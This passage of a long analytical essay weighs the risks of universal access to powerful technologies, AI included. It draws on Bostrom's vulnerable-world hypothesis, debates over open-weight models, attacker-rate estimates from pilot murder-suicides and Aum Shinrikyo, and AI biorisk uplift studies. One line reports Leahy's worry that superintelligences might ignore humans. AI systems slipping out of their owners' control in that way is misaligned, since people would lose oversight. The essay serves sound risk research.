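But deterrence requires a victim, or someone acting for the victim, to find out who attacked and to threaten something the attacker cares about. States have territory and cities, and a missile can usually be traced to where it was launched. A person who releases a pathogen in an airport may never be identified, and the threat of death can't deter someone who wants to die. By definition, deterrence fails against Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would attack even if it meant great harm to themselves.

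If the threat of retaliation restrained 99.9999% of the 8.3 billion people alive, 8,300 would remain unrestrained. The case for the unit veto holds only if practically everyone can be deterred and identified. A few exceptions would defeat it if the weapon were powerful enough, though a weaker weapon would require more.

### Access as protection from domination

People who favour wide access to AI usually appeal less to retaliation than to the idea that everyone will be able to protect themselves. In a 2023 debate with Connor Leahy, the programmer George Hotz agreed that intelligence was dangerous. He feared a small group having a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, while he had none. He compared that group to a farmer who rules many chickens because he is cleverer than they are. He thought his best protection against an AI that tried to manipulate him would be an AI of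 his own.

Hotz also named the premise his argument depends on. He said encryption clearly favours the defender and nuclear bombs clearly favour the attacker, but it is unclear which side AI favours.

Leahy shared Hotz's fear of small groups misusing AI, but he doubted that people would be part of the balance. He thought that unless somebody solved hard technical problems first, many superintelligences would fight or cooperate with each other and ignore humans. He was also more hopeful than Hotz that people could coordinate to keep dangerous systems from being built. Hotz thought this would take so much tyranny that he would rather die than live under it. That preference is a value judgement, so two people could disagree about it even if they agreed on every probability.

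Three years later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a more optimistic version of the argument in *The Future is for Everyone* (2026). If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but Zuckerberg expects that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. Similarly, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their systems.

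Equally good lawyers can offset each other because a court has a judge, rules, and two known parties who take turns. A software attacker, by contrast, picks the time and the target, and may need only one owner who hasn't yet installed a fix. Software does give defenders an advantage, since one person can find a flaw and send the fix to everyone. Zuckerberg cites open-source software as evidence that having more people look for flaws makes systems more secure.

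The two sides disagree here about whether defence scales with access. In the earlier illustrative figures for the four-factor formula, defences stopped 90% of attacks, and universal access caused 2,000 times as many catastrophes as access for vetted experts. To bring the number back down to the experts' level, universal access would have to improve the defences enough to stop 99.995% of attacks.

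Zuckerberg doesn't expect equal access to produce the balance. He wants defenders to have more computing power than attackers, and sometimes better models. He also wants AI companies to give governments early versions so they can repair critical systems before the public release. An argument for both universal access and a permanent lead for defenders needs a reason why the lead will last, especially if anyone can download the models.

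He also describes how the balance could fail. An AI that improves itself might get a hundred times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of computing power, and so outweigh everyone else with only a fraction of the world's computers. He proposes reserving most computing power for people's own goals. But at his figure of a hundred, a system with 5% of the world's computing power would have about five times the effective power of everyone else combined.

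David Wroe, a security analyst, replied to Zuckerberg in *Balance of terror*, reprinted by Open Forum. He observes that Cold War strategists spent whole careers working out a stable nuclear strategy for two main players, and that universal access would involve 8.3 billion. Even if a stable balance exists, he thinks people might reach it only after a period of great damage, and that this damage could prevent them from reaching it at all. If the transition killed 10 million people and the new balance then saved 100,000 lives a year, it would take a century to make up the loss.

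Wroe also objects to the baseline. Zuckerberg mostly compares wide access with a few people holding all the power, but governments could instead regulate access under laws that voters can change. Showing that universal access is better than a monopoly doesn't show that it is better than regulated access.

Zuckerberg is most cautious about biology. He says that there are few precedents, that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a serious problem, and that he would change course if harmful examples began to appear. Waiting for examples is reasonable when the first ones are likely to be small. Wroe takes the special treatment of biology as a sign that the balance of power isn't reliable elsewhere either. I think this is too quick, since defence could scale with access for software but not for pathogens. That possibility does mean, though, that nobody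 can infer a balance of power from claims about "AI" in general.

The technology newsletter Platformer raised an objection closer to Leahy's, that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds the power when people may not be able to control the systems at all. A balance of power between people who each have an AI requires the AIs to do what their owners want.

### Hanson's objections and the danger of control

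In November 2018, before Bostrom's paper appeared in a journal, the economist Robin Hanson responded to it in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He mainly doubts the conclusions that readers were drawing from the hypothesis, and doesn't claim to refute it.

Many people in technology were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs, aircraft and computers. Hanson had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly's 2012 remark that one person working alone can't kill more people today than two thousand years ago. He also quoted Sandberg, who had looked at an index of how lethal historical weapons were and found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar,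 and heavy weapons need large support teams. One of Hanson's readers objected that a thief doesn't pay what the weapon cost to build.

The absence of an upward trend in harm is a good reply to someone who says the danger is already growing. It is a weaker reply to Bostrom, because his black ball would cause a sudden jump in harm. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bombings of 1945 from a graph of bomb damage drawn in 1944.

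Hanson also worries about reasoning from extreme cases, which lawyers have long considered a bad way to make law. One person can describe an unlikely catastrophe that stronger government would prevent, another can describe one that it would cause, and the two are very hard to weigh against each other. Bostrom says in the paper that he will write almost nothing about the possible downsides of more policing and global governance, partly because people already know them. Hanson thinks that anyone looking for new advantages of strong governance should look equally hard for new disadvantages.

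*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that states caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold of killing 15% of the world's population. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10%, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20% of Cambodia's population. The essay also argues that a world government with total surveillance would have a reason to hunt down dissenters, because it would have to stay in power to do its job, and that no other state could stop it or take in people who fled. This challenges premise (6), that the baseline escapes devastation.

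Bostrom's defenders can answer that he analyses such control without simply recommending it, as the essay acknowledges. It quotes him as offering only a "pro tanto reason" for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. But a government deciding whether to restrict a technology needs more than a pro tanto reason. It needs to know the chance of devastation with the controls as well as without them, and Bostrom doesn't estimate it.

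Most restrictions are also much milder than a world government. A licence for buying explosives, for example, doesn't require everyone to wear a camera. The strongest version of the objection therefore applies only where milder controls would fail, as they would with easy nukes. Milder controls might be enough for a technology that needs a rare material.

### Independence and adaptation

The calculations by Bostrom and Sotos assume that each person decides independently whether to attack, but real attackers recruit and imitate each other, and fight on the same side in wars.

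If a million people each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack is 63%. If they instead belong to a thousand groups of a thousand, and the members of each group either all attack or all refrain, the chance of any attack falls to 0.1%, but any attack involves a thousand people. Each person's chance is still one in a million, and the average number of attackers is still one. Assuming independence therefore exaggerates the danger from a device that one person can use to end civilization. It can also understate the danger from bombs that each destroy one city, because in this example a hundred independent people would almost never all attack by chance, while a group of a thousand might.

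Not knowing how dangerous people are has a similar effect. In the earlier example, where 8 million people are able to end civilization, it has about a 45% chance of surviving a century and a 0.03% chance of surviving a thousand years. That assumes each person has a one in a billion chance of ending it each year. Suppose instead that the chance is equally likely to be two in a billion for everyone or zero for everyone. The average is the same, but civilization's chance of surviving is now about 60% for a century and 50% for a thousand years. Using only the average in the formula understates the chance of survival because it leaves out the possibility that there is no danger.

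The calculations also assume that each person's yearly chance of destroying civilization stays constant. But people and institutions usually respond to a danger by locking up materials, watching for warning signs or inventing a countermeasure. If the overall yearly risk starts at 0.8% and falls by 2% of its value each year, the risks add up to 0.4 over all future time, and civilization has a 67% chance of never being destroyed this way. If the number of people with access also grows by 2% a year, that growth offsets almost all of the improvement, and civilization's eventual destruction is again almost certain.

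*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* bases its case for fast progress on the idea that one invention can close a vulnerability opened by another, a possibility Bostrom also acknowledges. It argues that dangerous technologies usually have several possible antidotes. Surveillance of laboratories might stop bioterrorism, for example, but so might cheap vaccines or better protective equipment. Developing more technologies at once would therefore make it more likely that an antidote arrives before or together with the danger, and developing them faster would shorten any wait for the antidote.

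This argument requires every black ball to have an antidote, and the main evidence given for that is the large number of harmless inventions. An antidote must also get from the laboratory to the people who need it, which faster research doesn't necessarily speed up, and attackers adapt too. Above all, society can adapt only if a first disaster leaves enough people and institutions to learn from it, or if a warning is clear enough for them to act before any disaster.

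### Whether the technology is the one in the argument

A word can change its meaning between two premises without anyone noticing. Consider this argument:

1. Anyone can download AI.
2. AI can enable a small group to kill millions of people.
3. Therefore anyone can download something that enables a small group to kill millions of people.

The conclusion doesn't follow if the first premise is about a model already on the internet and the second is about a system that a company might build in ten years, even though the argument looks valid and someone may have good reasons for each premise. Logicians call this equivocation. The remedy is to replace the general term with one particular system everywhere it occurs and check whether each premise is still true. Arguments for universal access need the same check, since "AI makes software more secure" may also be true of one system and false of another.

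Nuclear weapons are a real example. Nielsen recounts that the weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee about a way to make a crude bomb that was so simple he refused to describe it. If "nuclear technology" meant only the design, it was frighteningly easy. But the design needed plutonium, so a premise about how easily people can build the bomb has to cover the material too.

Specialists can also wrongly dismiss a danger because it seems too strange. Nielsen quotes Admiral William Leahy (not the Leahy of the debates), who said, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, but his experience was with chemical explosives and was of little use in judging fission. So a person who denies that a technology is of the dangerous kind has to support that claim by examining the technology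 itself, just like a person who affirms it.

### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

After all these checks there may still be a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for it. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

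P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it is flawed. A report gives the first figure. The formula is a theorem of probability theory, so the only difficulty is estimating the probabilities that go into it.

In their example, a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The chance of both is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Adding the roughly one in a billion chance of a catastrophe if the argument is sound brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

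The table adds three cases with invented figures.

| What the argument concludes | Chance that it is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | about one in a million |
| Impossible | 0.1% | 0.1% | one in a million |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.99% |
| 99% | 30% | 5% | 71% |

Allowing for error hardly changes a moderate estimate that rests on a good argument. It raises extremely low estimates and lowers extremely high ones, so the formula applies both to a proof that universal access is harmless and to a proof that it is fatal. Finding a flaw in the second proof doesn't reduce the chance of catastrophe to zero, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

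The chance of a hidden error may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. They also report that hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it.

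"Probing the Improbable" divides errors into three kinds and gives a historical example of each. An error in the calculation destroyed a Mars probe in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. An error in the theory led Lord Kelvin to put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. In an error in the model, people understand the theory but leave something out when applying it, as happened with the Castle Bravo nuclear test.

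On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its designers at Los Alamos were excellent physicists who knew that lives were at stake. They had predicted 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb released 15 because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

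Eight years earlier, the same laboratory had produced an argument that held up. Edward Teller had worried during the war that a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. He and his colleagues Konopinski and Marvin examined this possibility in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), they considered several reactions, including those of nitrogen, and found that the burning air would lose energy too fast to keep the reaction going, even around a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. They found a large safety margin but recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

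An essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* revived the fear in the 1970s. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, answered that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of probability. In the formula, this sets P(X|A) to zero. He was right about the air. But someone deciding before the first test would also have needed P(not A), the chance that the physicists had overlooked something, and Castle Bravo shows that they sometimes did. (Two cases are far too few to say how often.)

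Particle accelerators are a less clear-cut case. One part of the safety case for a collider at Brookhaven put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere is about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The argument did have a gap, because it relied on the survival of the Earth and the stars without allowing for people only being able to observe a world that survived. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this and repaired the argument, and their estimate of the risk was still very low.

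*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* gives an even more extreme figure. A physicist who had studied whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable, so the figure is practically useless for deciding how worried to be, and the chance of a mistake in the argument matters far more.

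Counting even a one-in-a-million risk when the whole world is at stake doesn't make every action unsafe. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. No known mechanism connects this with the end of the world, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause it, and the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection that counting tiny risks would rule out every action isn't relevant to AI at present, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim for it are far from tiny.

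Independent arguments can reduce the remaining doubt. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued first that small black holes would evaporate, then that stable ones couldn't shed their electric charge, and finally that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The danger is real only if all three arguments are wrong. Ten arguments that all assume people act independently don't reduce doubt in this way, because they would all fail if that assumption were wrong.

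Judging universal access requires applying the formula to the baseline as well. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the safety argument for open release is flawed, and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it is. This adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of universal access. If the argument for leaving the technology with one government is just as likely to be flawed, and a flaw there is just as dangerous, the baseline risk also rises by 0.2 points, and the difference between the two risks stays the same.

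## Estimating how many people would use it to do harm

Everyone who has modelled the danger has guessed how many people would use the technology to cause mass death. In the earlier four-factor formula, *i* is the share of people with access who try this each year. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos mentions an older model by Cooper, who gave each person a one-in-10-million chance per year of releasing a deadly pathogen. Neither Cooper nor Sotos got his figures by counting attacks.

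Estimating *i* from cases means dividing the number of attempts by the person-years of access, which is the number of people with access multiplied by the number of years. For example, four attempts among 2 million people over five years would be four in 10 million person-years, or 0.4 per million people a year. Whoever makes the estimate first has to decide what counts as an attempt and who had access.

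### Who would want to

In *Who would destroy the world?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) compares two imaginary worlds. In one, almost every citizen can use weapons that would destroy the world, but they are all peaceful. In the other, there is one such weapon and only a quarter of the people can use it, but they are all psychopaths. The second world is more dangerous even though far fewer people have access.

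*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) asks who would push a button that killed everyone. Such a person would have to accept their own death and want everybody else to die. That excludes most terrorists and nearly all governments, because they want to rule or free people who are still alive. Even suicide bombers usually die for a group that they expect to survive them.

Torres still worries about religious groups that expect an apocalypse, environmentalists who want to rid the planet of humans, and individuals with private grudges, who are probably the largest group. The paper also covers rogue states and superintelligent AI. Torres thinks the two students who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 would have pushed the button. Nobody can check this, and the reasoning is weak. Torres supposes that they wanted revenge on bullies and a spectacular way to show their power, but pushing the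 button would leave nobody alive to see it.

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which killed about a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the usual example of a group that wanted mass death. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, writes that it sought weapons to kill nearly all humans. According to Torres, the sect expected a third world war that only its members and people "with great karma" would survive, and the subway attack was meant to help start it. If both accounts are right, Aum would probably not have pushed Torres's button, which would have killed its own members, but it might well have used a weapon that spared them. Torres knows of no major sect that has wanted to kill everyone including itself, and the 39 members of Heaven's Gate who died in 1997 killed only themselves.

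So *i* depends on the technology as well as the people. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) sorts dangerous people by goal: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting an apocalyptic war, or causing extinction. Ted Kaczynski, the American who sent bombs through the post, wanted to end industrial society, not humanity. He might count towards *i* for a technology that could wreck the economy but not for one that would kill everybody.

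Beliefs are a poor substitute for counts of attacks, because hardly any of the people who expect the world to end are trying to end it. The University of British Columbia's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a survey of 1,409 Americans in which nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime.

### A rate from airline pilots

Airline pilots are a useful group to count because each could already kill a hundred people or more on an ordinary working day, with little preparation. Their record is therefore better evidence of intent than the record of people who would first have to build a weapon.

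Insurance Journal (2022) reported four suspected or confirmed cases since 2013 in which a pilot deliberately crashed an airliner, killing 554 people in total. Investigators have confirmed two of them, in Namibia in 2013 and in the French Alps in 2015. The other two, the Malaysian airliner that disappeared in 2014 and the China Eastern crash of 2022, are suspected cases.

Intersec's *Pilot Mass-Murder Suicides* cites an International Air Transport Association estimate of 601 million flights from 2004 to June 2022. There seem to have been no such crashes between 2004 and 2012, so the rate for the whole period is four in 601 million flights, or about one in 150 million.

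But *i* is a rate per person, and turning flights into pilots takes an assumption. Suppose that every flight has two pilots and that a pilot makes 250 flights a year. Then

person-years = 601 million × 2 / 250 ≈ 4.8 million

*i* ≈ 4 / 4.8 million ≈ 0.83 per million a year

Four is a small count, and chance could easily have made it two or seven. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of four rare, independent events runs from 1.09 to 10.24. Dividing both ends by 4.8 million person-years gives 0.23 to 2.1 per million people per year. If 5 billion people had the same rate, about 4,200 of them would try each year, with a 95% interval of 1,100 to 10,700.

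The interval covers chance but not doubts about what happened or how often pilots fly. Changing those inputs moves the answer too.

| Input | Rate per million people a year | Attempts a year among 5 billion people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four crashes, 250 flights per pilot | 0.83 | 4,200 | 1,100 to 10,700 |
| Only the two confirmed crashes | 0.42 | 2,100 | 250 to 7,500 |
| Four crashes, 500 flights per pilot | 1.7 | 8,300 | 2,300 to 21,300 |

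All three rates are higher than Cooper's one in 10 million and close to the one in a million that Bostrom thought plausible for his apocalyptic residual. They support the pessimists less than they seem to, because the four crashes killed an average of 139 people each, and nobody knows whether those pilots would have acted if the result had been a million deaths. If one in a thousand of them would have, the estimate falls from 4,200 attempts a year to about four. The estimate therefore depends on people's willingness to kill on a larger scale, which the crashes don't measure.

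One also cannot infer the rate of deliberate crashes from how many pilots are unhappy. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a review of research on depression and suicide among airline pilots, cites a survey in which 4.1% of pilots had thought about self-harm or being better off dead in the previous two weeks. That is about 50,000 pilots with such thoughts for every one who deliberately crashes an airliner in a given year.

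Insurance Journal also notes that murder-suicides are causing a growing share of airline deaths. That share would grow even if *i* stayed the same, because aircraft have become more reliable and pilots make fewer fatal errors, so the trend may not mean that *i* is rising.

### Rates from mass killings and from Aum

The estimated rate of mass killings depends heavily on the definition. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a country of 300 million people has ten attacks a year in which somebody tries to kill as many strangers as possible. That is one attacker per 30 million people a year, or about 170 a year among 5 billion. Counting every incident with four or more deaths would give a higher rate, but it would include men who murdered their families and had no interest in killing anybody else.

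Assuming none have been missed, there was one group like Aum between 1985 and 2024. About 6.5 billion people were alive on average during that period, which makes 260 billion person-years. The rate is therefore about 4 groups per trillion person-years, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 21. Among 5 billion people, that would mean about one such group every 50 years, with a range from one every 9 years to one every 2,000 years.

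The pilots' rate is about 200,000 times as high as Aum's, largely because the two figures measure different things. Pilots could act alone in minutes, while Aum's leaders had to recruit scientists and build a weapons programme, and most people who might have liked to do the same never got that far. The Aum figure is therefore probably much too low for a technology that anyone can use. The pilots' figure may be much too high for one that kills millions, because it counts people who mainly wanted to die.

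### Why there are so few attacks

Hundreds of millions of people can drive and could kill strangers with a car, but very few ever try. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says the first thing to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. He answers that most people don't want to do it and are busy.

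This is the best evidence against a high *i*. What it implies for a new technology depends on why the attacks are so rare.

| Why attacks are rare | What would follow if a far more destructive means became easy |
|---|---|
| Few people want many deaths | About as many attempts as now, each much worse |
| Attackers copy familiar methods | Little change until someone used it, then a wave of imitators |
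| Planning is hard | Many more attempts, because people who already want to attack now could |
| Police intervene | More successful attacks, if preparations became harder to notice |

Driving into a crowd takes hardly any planning and gives the police hardly any warning, so neither difficulty nor policing can explain much of why car attacks are rare. A lack of examples to imitate can't explain it either once the news has reported a few attacks and the method is widely known. Car attacks are most likely rare because few people want to kill many strangers.

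Some evidence suggests imitation. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* compares fatal accidents in the United States before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A fatal accident in the year after the attacks was 3.68 times as likely to be a pilot's suicide as one before them. There were four pilot suicides in the first year, three in the second and one in the third. Only the first year's increase was statistically significant.

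*Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident*, a similar study of the 2015 crash in the Alps, found that 3 of 454 fatal US accidents in the two years after the crash were suicides, compared with 6 of 1,292 in the five years before. The share rose by a factor of 1.4, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 5.7, so the crash could have prevented suicides, made no difference or caused many. Only one passenger died in those nine suicide crashes, so the study is evidence about the imitation of suicide but provides little evidence about mass murder.

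If attackers do imitate each other, *i* isn't a constant, and a quiet first decade of universal access would say less about the second.

Difficulty matters more for biology. Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who fears that many people would kill millions if it were easy and that AI could give them the skill they lack. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, replies that people who have the skill don't necessarily want to use a biological weapon. American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, are still the deadliest biological attack in modern US history.

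The numbers make this reply less reassuring. The people who earned those PhDs after 2001 have lived about 3 million person-years since graduating. The absence of a deadlier attack in that time is compatible, at the 95% level, with up to 1.2 successful attacks per million graduates a year, so biologists could still be as dangerous as the pilots. Batalis herself says that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people.

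A count of completed attacks already leaves out the ones that police stopped. Multiplying that count by 1 − *d*, the share of attempts that defences fail to stop, would subtract the foiled attacks twice. If defences stop 90% of attempts, ten completed attacks imply a hundred attempts. An estimate of *i* should therefore include people whom police arrested before they could attack, as well as those who tried and failed.

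Suppose the reassuring explanation is right and few people want to kill many strangers. That is good news only while each of them can do limited damage. In the invented example, there were still about 170 attackers a year among 5 billion people. If each killed ten people, they would kill 1,700 a year, which would barely change global death statistics. But suppose they had what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap and simple procedure that lets an ordinary person do catastrophic damage. If one in a hundred of them killed a million people with it, the average would be 1.7 million deaths a year.

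We also can't use car attacks to estimate how many people want everybody to die, because a car is useless for that. Even if there were thousands of such people, they would be missing from the count of car attacks.

### The Petrov Day exercises

People who would destroy the world are unlikely to admit it if asked. The online forum LessWrong has run something closer to an experiment, though it was meant as a ceremony. Its members celebrate 26 September as Petrov Day, after Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged on that date in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. From 2019, the forum's staff gave selected users codes that could take down its front page, which thousands of people visit every day.

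| Year | Users with codes | What a code could do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | a few hundred at most | Take down LessWrong's front page for the day | Nobody did |
| 2020 | 270 | Take down LessWrong's front page for 24 hours | A deceived user took it down |
| 2021 | 100 on LessWrong, 100 on the Effective Altruism Forum | Take down the other forum's front page for the day | Nobody did |

In 2020 someone sent a user a false message saying that they belonged to a special group of 30 users, and that the site would go down unless at least five of the group entered their codes within half an hour. The user believed it and entered the codes, and the page went down. This user was trying to save the site, so the case doesn't count towards *i*.

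The four-factor formula leaves such cases out. To include them, let *a* be the yearly chance that a person with access causes a catastrophe by mistake or because somebody tricked them. The expected number of catastrophes a year becomes

*N* × (*i* × *s* × (1 − *d*) + *a*)

With 5 billion users and an *a* of one in a billion, accidents and tricks would cause five catastrophes a year, ten times as many as malicious users caused in the earlier illustration with the weaker defences.

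Torres gives an example with far fewer people. If 500 people each had a 1% chance per decade of pushing a doomsday button by accident, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of them did so within a decade. Torres sees no connection between morality and avoiding errors, so vetting people for good character wouldn't help much. Vetting them for intelligence might, but Torres's two texts from 2016 differ on this. In the longer paper, Torres doubts that cleverer agents make fewer mistakes, while the later article cites studies in which they have fewer accidents.

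Nobody among the 470 users in 2020 and 2021 seems to have taken down a page out of malice. But zero cases among 470 people is compatible with up to 0.8% of such users, or 8,000 per million, being willing to do it on a given day. A test this small can't detect a rate of one in a million, since even a million participants would include only one such person on average.

The stakes were also tiny, and the organizers had picked people they trusted. One recipient in 2021 thought the email looked like an invitation to a murder-mystery game, and another user pointed out that a newcomer had little reason to believe the button was real. Someone who would never press a real button might press one in a game. Someone else might refuse for fear of annoying their friends, but that fear would do little to stop a person who wanted to end the world.

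Bystanders can also change the incentives. In 2022 there were four betting markets about the exercise. According to *petrov day retrospective 2022*, several people worried that the markets would give someone a reason to take the page down, or to do it sooner. Some bet that the page would go down just to make it more profitable for others to leave the button alone.

### From today's users to everyone

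Pilots differ from the 5 billion people to whom we are applying their rate, because airlines train them for years and doctors examine them regularly. If this selection keeps out nine in ten of those who would crash an aircraft, the rate for everyone is ten times as high, and the 4,200 attempts a year become 42,000. The rate could also be lower than the pilots' rate. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster* notes that in every study of suicide by aircraft, all the pilots who did it were men. This is weak evidence about women, since most pilots are men, but if women practically never did it, the rate for a population of both sexes would be roughly half.

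Where access takes years of training, the share of dangerous people among those trained may be higher than in the general population, because training can also attract people who intend harm. Sotos mentions someone who learns a technology specifically to end civilization. Under universal access that person would be one among billions, so the share would be lower, but the person would be just as dangerous.

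A more powerful weapon may also change who is willing to attack. Someone who would kill a crowd of strangers might refuse to use a weapon that would also kill his own children. For other people, a more powerful weapon would remove the reason not to act. Torres gives the example of negative utilitarians, who think that the aim of morality is to minimize suffering. Some versions of this view seem to recommend painlessly ending all life. Even someone who accepted that conclusion would have no reason to set off an ordinary bomb, because it would only add to the suffering. A count of past attacks would therefore miss such people, however many of them there were.

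## Testing whether access gives ability and whether defences hold

A person who wants to kill thousands may still be unable to do it. In the four-factor formula, *s* is the chance that an attempt would work if nobody interfered, and *d* is the share of workable attempts that defences stop. Because nobody can run an experiment on mass murder, researchers give volunteers a harmless task that takes similar skills and count how many manage it. They have done this mostly with AI and biology, because a chatbot might teach beginners what they need to know to make a pathogen.

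### Why a test needs a control group

Uplift is the increase in ability that comes from the technology itself, and measuring it requires a control group without the technology. Suppose that 30 out of 100 volunteers with an AI model write a workable plan for some difficult task. The model has added 2 percentage points if 28 out of 100 volunteers with only a search engine also manage it, and 30 points if none of them do.

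Two experiments from 2023 had no control group. In one, by Soice and colleagues, three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to draw up plans for a biological attack. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, point out that nobody compared the chatbots' help with what the students could have found on the internet. In the other, by Gopal and colleagues, a team connected with the biosecurity organization SecureBio, participants questioned an open-weight model about obtaining pandemic viruses.

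These experiments soon turned up in policy debates. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, wrote that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly, and gave help with biological weapons as one reason. A critic writing as 1a3orn traced the references for that reason to the same two experiments, and complained that badly supported fears about existing models were reaching governments through a chain of citations. Others replied that Seger and colleagues hadn't called for a ban on existing models, and had said in a footnote that they didn't claim these were already too risky.

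One of Gopal's co-authors, speaking only for themselves, accepted much of the criticism. The team had discussed a search-engine control beforehand and decided against it. The co-author agreed that without one, the study didn't show that the open models of 2023 made beginners more dangerous, but still thought that future models would, because a good model works like a cheap tutor, answering questions a beginner would otherwise take to an experienced colleague. The co-author asked sceptics whether they would also bet on AI having almost no effect on ordinary biology research over the next three to ten years.

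1a3orn had asked what the experiment was for if the conclusion was about future models, and it is hard to see a good answer. The argument about tutors depends on two premises, that models will become good tutors and that the lack of a tutor is what stops attackers. An uncontrolled experiment with a 2023 model supports neither. But the question about the bet is fair, because anyone who expects AI to speed up biology has to explain why it would speed up only the harmless kind. 1a3orn didn't claim that it would, but thought that speeding up all laboratory work by 40%, including the terrorists', would probably be good for the world overall.

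### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, apply the idea behind control groups to whole arguments about misuse. They ask how much open-weight models add to the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search, and they assess this marginal risk in six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
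2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk in spite of these defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Gopal's study, for instance, neither described the existing risk nor gave evidence of marginal risk. They add that an incomplete study can still be right, but that it does not by itself show that open-weight models increase the danger.

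The same method can also confirm a fear. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because open-weight models had made such images much easier to produce than Photoshop had, and people had already made vast numbers of them. They judged it low in early 2024 for programs that search software for flaws. The marginal risk of open-weight models therefore differs from one kind of harm to another.

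Assessing only marginal risk can hide a large total increase when the baseline keeps moving. Suppose each new open-weight model raises attackers' chance of success by 20% over the previous one. Every developer could truthfully say that their release adds little to what is already available, but after ten releases the chance is 6.2 times what it was at the start. The 20% increase is the relevant figure for a developer deciding about the tenth release, but comparing universal access with a world without the technology requires the total increase.

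Few evaluations provide either number. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most still don't measure models systematically against existing tools and closed models.

### A trial in a real laboratory

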